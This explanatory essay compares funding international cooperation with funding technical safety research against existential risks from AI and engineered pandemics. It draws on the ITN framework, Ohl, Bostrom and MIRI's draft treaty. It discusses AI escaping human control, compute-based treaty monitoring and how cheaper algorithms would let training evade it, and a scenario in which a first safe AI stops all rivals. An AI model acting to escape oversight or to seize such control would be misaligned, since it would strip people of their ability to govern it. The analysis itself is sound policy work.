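# Is International Cooperation Against Existential Risk Neglected, and What Would More Effort Be Worth?

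## The question and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control get most of the attention today. Nuclear war, extreme climate change and asteroid impacts also appear on most lists. Foundations, governments and individual researchers who want to lower these risks have limited money and time, so they have to choose where the next million dollars or year of work should go. They can try to get countries to act together against a risk, or fund science and engineering that makes the technology itself less dangerous.

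Cooperation work is research, advocacy, diplomacy and institution-building meant to get states to act together against a risk. For AI, an example is campaigning for a treaty in which the United States and China accept common rules for their largest AI projects. For pandemics, it could be designing an international licensing system for companies that make DNA to order, so that a buyer refused by companies in one country cannot order from companies in another.

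Technical safety research is scientific and engineering work that makes a technology less dangerous or defends against it. One example is AI alignment research, the search for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For pandemics, an example could be work on a vaccine platform, a production method that can be reused for different viruses, so that a vaccine against a new virus is ready sooner.

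The two kinds of work aren't cleanly separate. Writing software that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences is engineering, and persuading every country to require it is diplomacy. The software achieves much less if suppliers in one country can skip it, and requiring it achieves nothing unless someone has written software that works. But the two jobs mostly call for different people, so a funder still has to choose between them.

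### Public goods, margins and counterfactuals

Both kinds of work aim at a global public good, which is a benefit that reaches people everywhere, that no one can be excluded from, and that isn't used up when someone enjoys it. A lower chance of human extinction fits this definition about as well as anything could. A shipment of food aid doesn't fit, because food eaten in one country is no longer available to another.

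Public goods are often underfunded. If a country with 4% of the world's people pays for a safety measure that benefits everyone equally, it bears the whole cost and its own citizens get 4% of the benefit. A government that counts only its own citizens will therefore buy less safety than the world as a whole would want, and will hope that others buy more. But one country may still pay for everyone. A rich country that could deflect an asteroid on its own, for example, would have good reason to do so even if every other country refused to contribute.

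The public-goods argument applies to technical research too. If the results of alignment research are published and anyone can use them, they are a global public good, and governments and companies have too little reason to fund them. The argument therefore shows that safety work in general is likely to be underfunded, but it does not by itself favour treaties over technical research.

Choosing between problems requires knowing the marginal value of work on each, which is the good done by the next unit of money or labour. This can differ greatly from the average over all units so far. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of mass immunisation of children. Immunisation is extremely effective, but governments and several large foundations already put a lot of effort into it, so it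 is less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor.

Marginal value also depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the added effort. Suppose a campaign helps to bring about a treaty in 2032 that governments would otherwise have signed in 2035. The campaign has added three years of the treaty, however long the treaty lasts, though this could still be worth a great deal if those are the dangerous years. The same applies to technical work, because another team may have been about to find the same result.

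### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can observe the marginal value of a dollar spent on preventing extinction. The usual way round this is to break it into factors that are easier to guess at one by one:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The ratios are called importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. The same product works for labour, with a year of someone's time in place of the dollar.

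Suppose solving 1% of a problem is worth 10 units of good, doubling the resources would solve 5% of it, and current spending is $50 million. An extra $1 million is a 2% increase, so it would solve about 2% of that 5%, or 0.1% of the problem, which is worth about 1 unit.

The figure is approximate because it spreads the 5% evenly over the doubling, as if each of the fifty added millions were equally useful. If each doubling adds the same benefit instead, the early millions solve more of the problem than the later ones, and the first solves roughly 0.14% of it, for 1.4 units. This difference is far smaller than the errors in real estimates.

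The case also shows that a donor who relies on the average result of past spending can badly overestimate what more money will achieve. Suppose the $50 million has already solved 20% of the problem. The average is then 0.4% per million, or 4 units, which is about four times what the next million delivers.

If spending were instead $500 million and the other figures stayed the same, the extra million would be a 0.2% increase and would do a tenth as much good, 0.1 unit. This is why people who use the framework favor neglected problems. But holding the other figures fixed is an assumption about the world. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the product holds by definition for any relation between total spending and total progress, so on its own it gives no information about the prospects of further work. Someone still has to estimate the 5% figure, which is the hard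 one to get for both alignment research and treaty-making.

The framework began as a rule of thumb for philanthropists. GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator then looking beyond its usual health charities, described three questions it would ask about each cause: what the problem is, what one could do about it, and who else is working on it. It wanted causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to their importance and tractability. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Holden Karnofsky developed this first version at GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt formally defined the factors in late 2014. 80,000 Hours based its own version on those definitions and called the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. It later replaced its qualitative score for solvability with the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve.

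Cotton-Barratt distinguished between scaling up work whose cost-effectiveness people roughly know, such as handing out bednets against malaria, and attempting a problem of unknown difficulty, where nobody can say in advance how much effort success will take. Alignment research and negotiating an AI treaty both look like the second kind, so people choosing between them lack the cost-effectiveness figures that bednet charities have. 80,000 Hours uses expected value in such cases, counting a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it.

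The GiveWell project later became Open Philanthropy and is now the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. It still uses the three criteria, but its *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) reports placing significantly more weight on importance than a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability, which it has found hard to judge over the medium term. A cause that looks stuck in its second year may make progress in its fifth. This seems especially likely for cooperation work, where an election or a crisis can change what governments will sign.

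Two cautions about using the framework bear directly on cooperation. One concerns the boundaries of the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that importance and neglectedness have to refer to the same problem, or the result will be wrong. It's an easy mistake to make here. Someone might enter the whole of AI risk under importance and then, under neglectedness, count only the few organisations that work on AI treaties. Cooperation work would come out looking wonderful. But no treaty could remove all of the risk, and other people are already working on the rest of it, so the prize has to be the part of the risk that cooperation could remove. (The same goes for technical research, of course.)

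The other caution is that these scores are imprecise. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, and adds the scores. It is reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when their totals differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference in the good done per extra person. It considers a gap of three or less more of a close call. If the next dollar did three times as much good in cooperation work as in technical research, scores of this kind could not reliably detect the difference, even though it would matter a lot to a funder.

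### The 2021 post and its open questions

*International cooperation as a tool to reduce two existential risks* (Ohl, 2021) makes a fairly full case for cooperation as a cause in its own right. Jeff Ohl posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Ohl argued that this community should give cooperation on AI and engineered pandemics a higher priority, partly because one careless country could undo everyone else's caution. Ohl acknowledged having no formal training in economics, international relations or philosophy, and having formed this view from books and papers.

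Ohl ended with a list of questions he could not answer, which are still relevant. One was how to measure the expected benefit of cooperation in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so that it could be compared with other causes. A QALY is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. Health economists use QALYs to compare treatments, usually with trial data, but as Ohl remarked, nobody can run a randomised trial on a UN resolution.

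He also asked which aggregator function best fits each major risk. This is a rule that turns each country's contribution to a public good into the level that all of them enjoy. The case for cooperation is much stronger if the most careless country sets the level of safety for everyone than if the most capable country does.

He also asked for the best ratio of technical research to cooperation research for each risk. In principle, this is the split at which the last dollar does equal good in both, because at any other split, moving money from one to the other could do more good. That answer is enough for someone who controls the whole budget, but a single donor also needs to know how the money is currently split. If the best ratio of technical to cooperation spending were three to one and the actual ratio were ten to one, a small donor should give everything to cooperation, even though the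 best split would put three quarters of the total into technical research.

The rest of Ohl's list is more practical:

- how much funding cooperation should get from people who give great weight to the long-run future
- how many researchers already study it
- which existential risks would benefit most from it
- how to divide effort between political advocacy and research on cooperation
- which enforcement mechanisms countries should adopt
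- how well present methods of monitoring work, and how much monitoring people would put up with.

### Three claims that people run together

People who argue for more work on international cooperation tend to conflate three claims: that cooperation is undersupplied, that few people work on it, and that more work on it would do much good. Each claim needs different evidence.

Cooperation is undersupplied when governments together do less than would leave them all better off. Theory gives some reason to expect this, and one can check it by comparing what states do with what would serve them jointly. Cooperation can be undersupplied even on a subject that thousands of people work on. Climate change has had decades of summits and a large academic literature, yet countries still cut emissions by less than would be good for them collectively.

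The neglectedness factor measures how many people already work on cooperation, which can be found by counting staff and budgets once someone has decided whom to count. Ohl gave a funding estimate but cautioned that it probably captured neglect poorly, and that the priority major governments give to the subject was likely a better measure. He may be right that government attention matters more. But while low priority among governments is evidence that cooperation is undersupplied, estimating how much one more researcher or advocate would add also requires knowing how many are already trying to raise that priority.

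The claim that more work would do much good is about marginal value, and it can be false even when the other two claims are true. 80,000 Hours gives a parallel example in research on ageing. Ageing lies behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health, but only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent it by addressing its causes. So few try partly because many scientists think it is very hard, which is also a reason for the next researcher to hesitate. An extra advocate for international cooperation might also change little, either because governments would refuse to give up any sovereignty whatever advocates do, or because they would cooperate anyway once the danger is plain.

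Additional work can be valuable even in a field where many people already work. Coefficient Giving says that it finds valuable opportunities in crowded fields when the problem is important enough, often because a donor with expertise can spot a particular gap. So the existence of many organisations working on AI diplomacy would not show that funding another is a mistake. A funder also needs to compare cooperation work with the alternatives. More money for cooperation could do a great deal of good, but technical research might do more with the same amount.

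## The case that cooperation is undersupplied and deserves more effort

The argument for more cooperation starts from the incentives that governments face. Ohl illustrates them with an imaginary pollutant. A country that emits it gains $10 billion and costs every other country $5 billion. Any single government has an easy decision, because emitting makes its country $10 billion richer whatever the others do. But if all 193 countries reason this way, each of them also suffers the damage from 192 others:

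$10 billion − (192 × $5 billion) = −$950 billion

Each country ends up $950 billion worse off than if nobody had polluted. A country that foresees this and abstains alone ends up $960 billion worse off, because it suffers the same damage and gives up its $10 billion gain. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by acting selfishly, but all of them lose when everyone does.

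An agreement can improve on this even if most countries stay out. Suppose four countries stop polluting together while the other 189 carry on. Each of the four gives up $10 billion and avoids $15 billion of damage from its three partners, so each comes out $5 billion ahead. The difficulty is keeping them in, because any one of the four could gain $10 billion by polluting again as long as the other three kept their word. A penalty of more than $10 billion would remove that incentive, which is why Ohl wants research on enforcement and suggests trade sanctions against countries that don't cooperate.

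Ohl admits that the model ignores the fact that real governments talk to each other, meet repeatedly, and rarely know the payoffs. Ohl uses it only to show how sensible decisions by each country can add up to a disaster for everyone. With existential risks, a country does the equivalent of polluting when it lets a hazardous AI project or a careless laboratory go ahead because the profits stay at home and most of the danger falls on foreigners.

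A national government can tax people to pay for defence or clean air. *Existential Risk* (2017), a Global Priorities Project report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, points out that nothing comparable exists at the global level. International law binds only the states that consent to an agreement, so a state can free ride by declining to sign. The report also notes that governments have few existing instruments to adapt to risks like superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every relevant intellectual task) or engineered pandemics, much as they had few when nuclear weapons first appeared.

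### The people who can't pay

Most of the people who would benefit from avoiding extinction have not been born. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) argues that this makes existential safety harder to supply than most global public goods. Even a world state would capture only a small part of the benefit, because its citizens would all be people alive now. Future people would gladly pay the present generation enormous sums for slightly more caution, Bostrom wrote, but they have no way to do so. The Global Priorities Project calls this "temporal free riding" because people today enjoy the benefits of doing nothing and leave the consequences to their descendants.

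This second gap may be much larger than the one between countries. A country with 4% of the world's people would value a reduction in risk 25 times as highly if it cared about everyone alive as much as about its own citizens. Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the future at stake is 10^16 lives, more than a million times the number of people alive now. It assumes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years. Anyone who counts all those lives equally will think governments undervalue safety by far more than a factor of 25.

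A treaty can stop governments from free riding on each other, but it doesn't stop them from neglecting future generations. If most of the undersupply comes from ignoring future people, perfect cooperation among self-interested governments would leave most of it in place.

Ignoring future generations may matter less than it seems. Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* that a policy based only on what present people would pay for their own safety would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. The best measures, such as AI safety work and early detection of new pathogens, are already worth funding for the sake of people alive today. Measures that could be justified only by concern for future generations cost more and achieve less. If so, governments that bargained well in their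 own citizens' interests would achieve most of the possible reduction in risk.

Andrew Leigh, an economist who serves in the Australian government, also made the incentive argument in a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He said that future people "cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages", and that each country has reason to hope others will pay for safer laboratories and stronger controls on advanced AI. He cited a model by the economist Charles Jones in which spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified even if future generations are given no weight. In the model's baseline version, the figure is above 8%.

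### Why agreements, and not just more research?

The argument so far applies to any work that makes the world safer, including technical research. The case for cooperation in particular depends on what countries can't do alone.

Leigh treats the probability of extinction as depending on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Risk rises with the first and falls with the second, so a society can lower it by restraining the one or building up the other. A country can add to defensive capacity by itself. If it pays for a better vaccine platform or a useful result in alignment research, it gets its share of the benefit even when nobody else contributes. Restraint is different. A country that slows its own AI companies bears the full cost, and if a rival then builds the dangerous system anyway, it may get almost nothing in return. Bostrom made the same point about arms races and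 dangerous lines of research, where every state might have to join because "a single defector could annul any benefits of collaboration." (Ohl calls these weakest-link problems.)

Ohl goes further, arguing that a lack of restraint can also waste AI safety research. If countries race to build highly capable AI, the winner may be a team that cut corners, and safety techniques it had no time to apply will have helped nobody. He concludes that people worried about existential risk should give international governance at least as high a priority as safety research until strong cooperation is in place. This doesn't quite follow, because although a race makes research less useful if teams ignore the results, it makes cheap, quick safety methods more useful if teams are willing to adopt them. Ohl's argument is strongest for methods that would delay the leading team by months.

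*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, goes further than Ohl did. It calls for governments to prohibit the technology outright, on the grounds that AI capabilities are improving much faster than anyone's ability to understand and control AI systems. If that is right, alignment research at its present pace won't be ready in time, and only an agreement can give it the years it needs. But the same gap could be a reason to spend far more on alignment research, and a ban would need its own technical work to detect violations.

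Most proposals are more modest. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece from September, proposes that the United States and China slow down long enough to set up checks against secret development, independent tests for dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. It would start with voluntary pledges between companies and move to binding rules later. According to the piece, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. A company can hardly fix that alone, because it loses business by setting a strict threshold if competitors choose looser ones.

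Better institutions might also help against risks that nobody has identified yet. The Global Priorities Project observes that hardly anyone in 1900 could have predicted nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics, and the next century may bring other risks that we can't predict now. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or useful, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that lets almost anyone cause enormous destruction and allows no effective defence. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if building one didn't take fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make. Ohl thinks that a world with working global institutions would respond to a black ball better than some 200 countries acting separately, and that this benefit may be larger than all the benefits of cooperating on risks we already know about.

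Technical research seems less suited than institutions to dealing with unknown threats, because it is hard to design a defence against an unknown weapon (though general-purpose defences such as vaccine platforms do cover some of these threats). But institutions don't adapt to new threats as easily as this argument requires. Inspectors who know how to count missiles can't necessarily inspect a data centre. The skills that carry over are probably things like running a secretariat and agreeing on how to share evidence. Ohl also acknowledges that stronger global institutions could make a single world government more likely, and with it a permanent totalitarian regime, which the Global Priorities Project lists as a risk in its own right. An estimate of what cooperation achieves should subtract that added risk.

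### Ohl's estimate: one catastrophe in twenty

Ohl thought that better cooperation alone could probably prevent at least 1 in 20 of the existential catastrophes that AI or engineered pandemics would otherwise cause. He had in mind measures like a UN Security Council resolution setting rules for AI development, backed by trade sanctions, and a treaty to monitor anyone capable of releasing an engineered pandemic.

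Turning this into an absolute reduction requires an estimate of the risk. Ohl used those of the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 10% for unaligned AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics. By preventing 1 in 20 of these catastrophes, cooperation would lower the combined risk of 13.3% by about 0.7 percentage points. The reduction is proportional to the risk, so if the combined risk were 5%, cooperation would lower it by 0.25 percentage points.

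The 1 in 20 estimate has much weaker support than its importance to the argument would suggest. Ohl offered it as a rough lower bound based on his own intuition, then supported it with an analogy to the Cold War. He guessed that an earlier commitment to arms control by the United States and the Soviet Union would have prevented about a tenth of the incidents that nearly led to nuclear war, and he took this as a sign that a reduction of the same order was plausible for AI and pandemics. The tenth doesn't come from any data set, and the analogy is generous because only a few governments had nuclear weapons, while an engineered virus might come from a small group that no treaty partner knows about. Ohl was only about 60% confident that cooperation could eliminate a significant proportion of these catastrophes.

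He then scored cooperation on the 80,000 Hours scales:

| Factor | Score | Ohl's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 14 | Cooperation could lower existential risk by about 0.5–1% |
| Neglectedness | 6 | Several organisations already work on it, and some give it only part of their budgets |
| Tractability | 4 | Past cooperation has a moderate record where the benefits were uncertain |

Ohl's importance score rightly covers only the risk that cooperation could remove. But we can't conclude much from the total score of 24. If cooperation could prevent only 1 catastrophe in 200, rather than 1 in 20, the total would still be 22, and 80,000 Hours would treat a two-point difference as a close call. A tenfold error in Ohl's main estimate could therefore leave the ranking of cooperation against technical research unchanged, or make it wrong without anyone noticing.

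### What the next dollar buys

Using the 1 in 20 figure to decide where money should go has a more basic problem. The figure describes the total effect of success, but a donation only slightly changes the chance of success.

Suppose that doubling the budgets of the organisations Ohl counted, which came to about $57 million a year, made strong cooperation one percentage point more likely. The extra money would then reduce existential risk by 1% of 0.67 percentage points, or 0.0067 points. If it made cooperation only 0.01 points more likely, the reduction would be a hundred times smaller. Everything Ohl says about the 1 in 20 figure is compatible with either assumption. His tractability score is supposed to show how much difference extra spending would make, but he bases it on a general impression of past treaties.

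Ohl offered one thought experiment about spending. With $1 billion, a campaign could buy 50 minutes of Super Bowl advertising for about $500 million, spend the rest on production, and reach nearly 100 million people with a warning about a US–China race to build advanced AI. Voters might then press their representatives for cooperation, which could make a treaty more likely, though Ohl didn't say by how much.

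A defender of his view can instead ask how much would be enough, and Shulman and Thornley's figures allow a rough answer. They estimate that lowering the risk of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least 5 billion people) by 0.1 percentage points over a decade would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, which gives $646 billion for Americans alone. By this estimate, $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by about 0.00015 percentage points.

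Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics imply a risk of about 1.4% per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. Preventing 1 catastrophe in 20 would reduce that by about 0.07 percentage points. Counting only the benefits to the United States, the billion-dollar campaign would justify its cost if it had about a 1 in 450 chance of producing cooperation that effective at the start of the decade. Someone who doubts that Super Bowl advertisements would work might still think a better-designed programme has that chance.

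This is probably the best reply to the objection. The benefit of success is so large that advocacy can be worthwhile even when it almost always fails. But the same reasoning can justify technical research, so it doesn't show that the money should go to cooperation. A donor with $1 billion to spend would want to know which of the two gives better odds, and Ohl's numbers don't include that comparison.

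### Can outsiders change what governments do?

Showing that governments cooperate too little also doesn't show that an advocate can get them to cooperate more. If a government free rides because it benefits from doing so, a well-argued report won't change its behavior.

In *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, Jenny Xiao described two further obstacles, drawing on the realist school of international relations, which sees states as rivals that can never be sure of each other's intentions. States fear that the other side will cheat, and a state may reject a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits its rival more. In Ohl's pollution example, a large enough penalty solves the problem because each country cares only about its own total, but a state that cares about its rank is harder to satisfy. This concern with relative gains matters most for AI, where the United States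 has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times. Having only two main parties makes negotiation simpler, but either one's gain in relative position is the other's loss.

Some of the undersupply seems to have causes that advocates can address. Shulman and Thornley listed measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that they expected to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. By the calculation above, these measures are worth their cost to the United States even if no other country contributes, but the government hasn't funded the full set. Free riding can't explain this, because a government that cared only about its own citizens would still have funded them all.

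Part of the explanation must be domestic. Leigh points out that ministers get little credit for successful prevention, because when it works, nothing happens. Individual voters have hardly any reason to study remote dangers. People also respond poorly to scale. The Global Priorities Project cites a 1992 study in which three groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88.

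This weakens the claim that countries' conflicting interests are the main obstacle, and with it part of the case for treaties. If the United States neglects measures that would pay for themselves, lobbying the US government may achieve more than international diplomacy. But it also makes advocacy look more promising, since governments' attention is easier to change than their interests. Shulman and Thornley think that people willing to spend their own time and money on raising the issue have a good chance of moving governments. They also leave a clear role for cooperation. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States on their conservative figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

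Advocates can also work on the obstacles that realists describe. Better monitoring makes cheating easier to detect, and payments to countries that gain less from a deal can make the deal more even. Advocates can start this work before governments are ready to negotiate, but it will be useful only if governments eventually become ready.

By September 2026 many prominent people were calling for international cooperation on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged AI competitors to cooperate and warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). A day later Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world had governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases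 and must now do the same for AI. In June the Hong Kong philosopher Brian Wong (2026) had proposed that the United States and China assess AI risks jointly and coordinate against malicious users, since a misaligned system would harm both countries regardless of how their rivalry turned out.

These statements show that the idea has support well beyond the Effective Altruism Forum, though they are poor evidence that advocacy works. The Korea Times traced the September debate to a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the push may have come more from inside the industry than from people campaigning for treaties. Speeches are also easy to make. When world leaders called for restraint at the UN that month, Anthony Aguirre welcomed the calls in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) but asked for practical solutions.

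If leaders are already convinced, another awareness campaign will add less than it would have in 2021, and drafting terms they could sign may add more. Leaders might also have become convinced without help. Ohl considered this one of the most plausible ways for his argument to fail. He thought it was more likely for engineered pandemics, which would hurt every country, than for AI, which might give one country a decisive advantage. An extra advocate would then make the least difference on pandemics, where agreement is easiest, and could add the most on AI, where governments have the strongest reasons to refuse.

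## The case for putting technical research first

People who would put the next dollar into technical research usually see some value in cooperation, but they doubt that more work on it would change much or worry about what it might lead to. Their arguments are largely independent, so someone can reject most of them and still put technical research first.

### Governments may cooperate anyway

Countries that distrust each other have often cooperated against a common enemy. If a laboratory leak or a runaway AI system frightened governments badly enough, they might negotiate within months, in which case years of earlier advocacy would have made little difference.

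Some sceptics reach the same conclusion for the opposite reason. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among the reasons people give for not trying to slow down AI, that it is practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone the public. Advocacy matters most when governments could go either way. Even someone who is 80% sure that governments will cooperate in time should divide their estimate of what advocacy achieves by only about five.

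The best reply is that governments can't safely wait for a clear warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on alignment for about two decades, now campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and some of its staff have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that waiting is unsafe because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. Delay also lets AI chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities. With an engineered pandemic, the first clear warning could be the catastrophe itself.

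Frightened governments would still need terms to sign and ways to check compliance, so the argument counts mainly against publicity campaigns. It also applies to technical research, because a scare big enough to prompt governments to act would probably prompt companies and science ministries to fund safety work. The argument favours research only if research takes longer than diplomacy to produce results, which is plausible for basic alignment work but less so for, say, stockpiling protective equipment.

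### Cooperation may run out of openings sooner

Ohl conceded that cooperation efforts would probably hit diminishing returns before technical research did, leaving less room for new people and money. An AI treaty, for example, depends mainly on two governments, and each has a limited number of officials who work on the subject. Once several organisations have met with those officials, another may have nothing new to tell them.

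New approaches are easier to try in technical research than in international cooperation. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades searching for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. If that is right, progress may look impossible until someone tries different concepts, and the best use of money is to pay more people to develop their own.

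But the next dollar can still do more good in a field that can use less money overall. Suppose cooperation work could make good use of $150 million a year and technical research $1 billion. If funders already spent $60 million a year on cooperation and $900 million on research, the two fields could use similar amounts of additional money, $90 million and $100 million. Ohl thought that spending even a fraction of the AI safety research budget on advocacy would probably reduce the risk somewhat.

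Technical research can also use up money without making progress. In the same update, MIRI described most of the alignment field as working on topics that miss the core difficulties or assume them away. If MIRI is right, far fewer projects are worth funding than are possible.

### Monitoring small groups

A treaty restrains only what its members can detect. Scientists can already build a smallpox-like virus from scratch, and the skill and equipment needed will probably become easier to get. Ohl doubted that even the richest countries could monitor this work closely enough, and he thought that successful surveillance might badly damage privacy.

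In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered how far international cooperation might have to go. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom left open whether this is true. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

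If almost anyone could cause that, police would have to stop every attempt before it succeeded. Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag that streams sound and video to computers. AI software looks for signs of forbidden work, and officers respond. The software could also blur intimate body parts and hide people's identities. Bostrom argued that the danger gives some reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he did not claim that this would be desirable overall.

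AI is easier to monitor than biology at present, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, which is few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to be useful.

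Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take

10^24 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^21

As algorithms improve, a job that occupies 16 chips today would fit on a single chip in less than three years, which is below the level at which anyone would need approval. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Without such restrictions, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. In a talk about the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also acknowledged that it is hard to verify compliance, particularly to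 tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

So the monitoring objection is strong for engineered pandemics and weaker for AI, though for AI it gets stronger each year that algorithms improve. It favours some technical research more than others. A vaccine platform still helps if a small group releases an unforeseen virus, while an alignment method does much less good against a group that won't use it. The objection is also a reason to fund research on monitoring, such as tamper-resistant mechanisms built into chips, which could reduce the need for inspections. The purpose of that technical research would be to make a treaty work.

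### The danger of a world government

If any small group could cause a catastrophe, one country with lax policing could endanger everyone. Bostrom's remedy would therefore need a global authority that could make every state monitor its own people.

Critics answer that this authority could itself cause a catastrophe. States have carried out the largest mass killings in history, and the Khmer Rouge killed around a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world state would have to keep power for centuries to serve its purpose, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and suppress any invention that might strengthen its opponents. It would probably also keep nuclear weapons and run the most powerful AI systems. If a faction with narrower aims took it over, no outside country would be left to resist.

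They also question whether strict control would reduce the danger from technology. Many dangerous inventions have antidotes, such as cheap vaccines for engineered viruses, and a clumsy regulator could delay the antidote along with the threat. Bans also mainly restrict people who obey them. For example, an international ban on using lasers to enrich uranium would stop companies that make fuel for power stations but probably wouldn't stop North Korea. On this view, it's better to let many researchers work quickly and independently, because that improves the odds that an antidote arrives in time. This is the best positive case for technical research in the dispute with Bostrom, but it assumes that antidotes exist and that we would survive until they arrive, and Bostrom is worried about an invention for which that isn't true.

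Supporters of cooperation can reply that actual proposals are much narrower than the panopticon. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips, inspecting data centres and restricting one area of research. They admit that a government could abuse some of these powers, especially the tracking of researchers. But they think the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave one to ten people in control of it. Ohl cited the ozone agreement, in which countries cooperated without giving up sovereignty. Even critics of a world state can accept limited international controls on particular technologies.

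This reply seems right about the treaties people are proposing now, but they may not stay narrow. If cheaper training let more people evade a treaty based on chips, its members would have to let it fail or extend surveillance to smaller computers and more people. The draft also gives the United States and China the initial seats on the council that would run the agreement, so other countries would have good reason to ask who could restrain those two.

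### A solution that needs nobody's permission

Unlike a treaty, a scientific result can sometimes protect people whose governments neither contributed nor agreed to it. Ohl imagined a device that makes a vaccine for any virus within seconds of touching a patient's saliva. Economists would call this a best-shot good. If one country invented it and others could copy it, pandemics would be nearly harmless.

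Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this case for AI in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs one determined and well-funded group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people to comply, and a unanimous strategy needs everyone to comply. Raising $100 million is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than pushing through global political change. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one is majoritarian, and halting one tends to need unanimity, which he called impossible.

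The argument depends on what Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect. Suppose AI improves in sharp jumps, so that the first system to cross some threshold of intelligence determines what happens to everyone. If that system is safe, it can prevent anyone from building an unsafe one, so a single group needs to succeed only once. Having mostly careful developers would not be enough, because one careless developer could get there first. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps were likely, but wanted a strategy that would also work without them. He admitted that the task would be extremely difficult, since the group would have to get it right on its first try and before anyone else finished a less careful system.

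A problem for this argument is Ohl's point that teams in a race may skip safety methods that slow them down. Yudkowsky's plan avoids this problem by having the first safe system stop the others, but the system's owners would then be imposing their decision on the whole world, which should also worry anyone who fears a permanent world government.

Protective inventions can also arrive late. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that defenders may eventually secure all critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, but AI systems could probably attack it before they finish.

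### How Yudkowsky and MIRI changed their minds

MIRI has changed its strategy several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It began an engineering-heavy research programme in 2017, but in December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that the programme had "largely failed".

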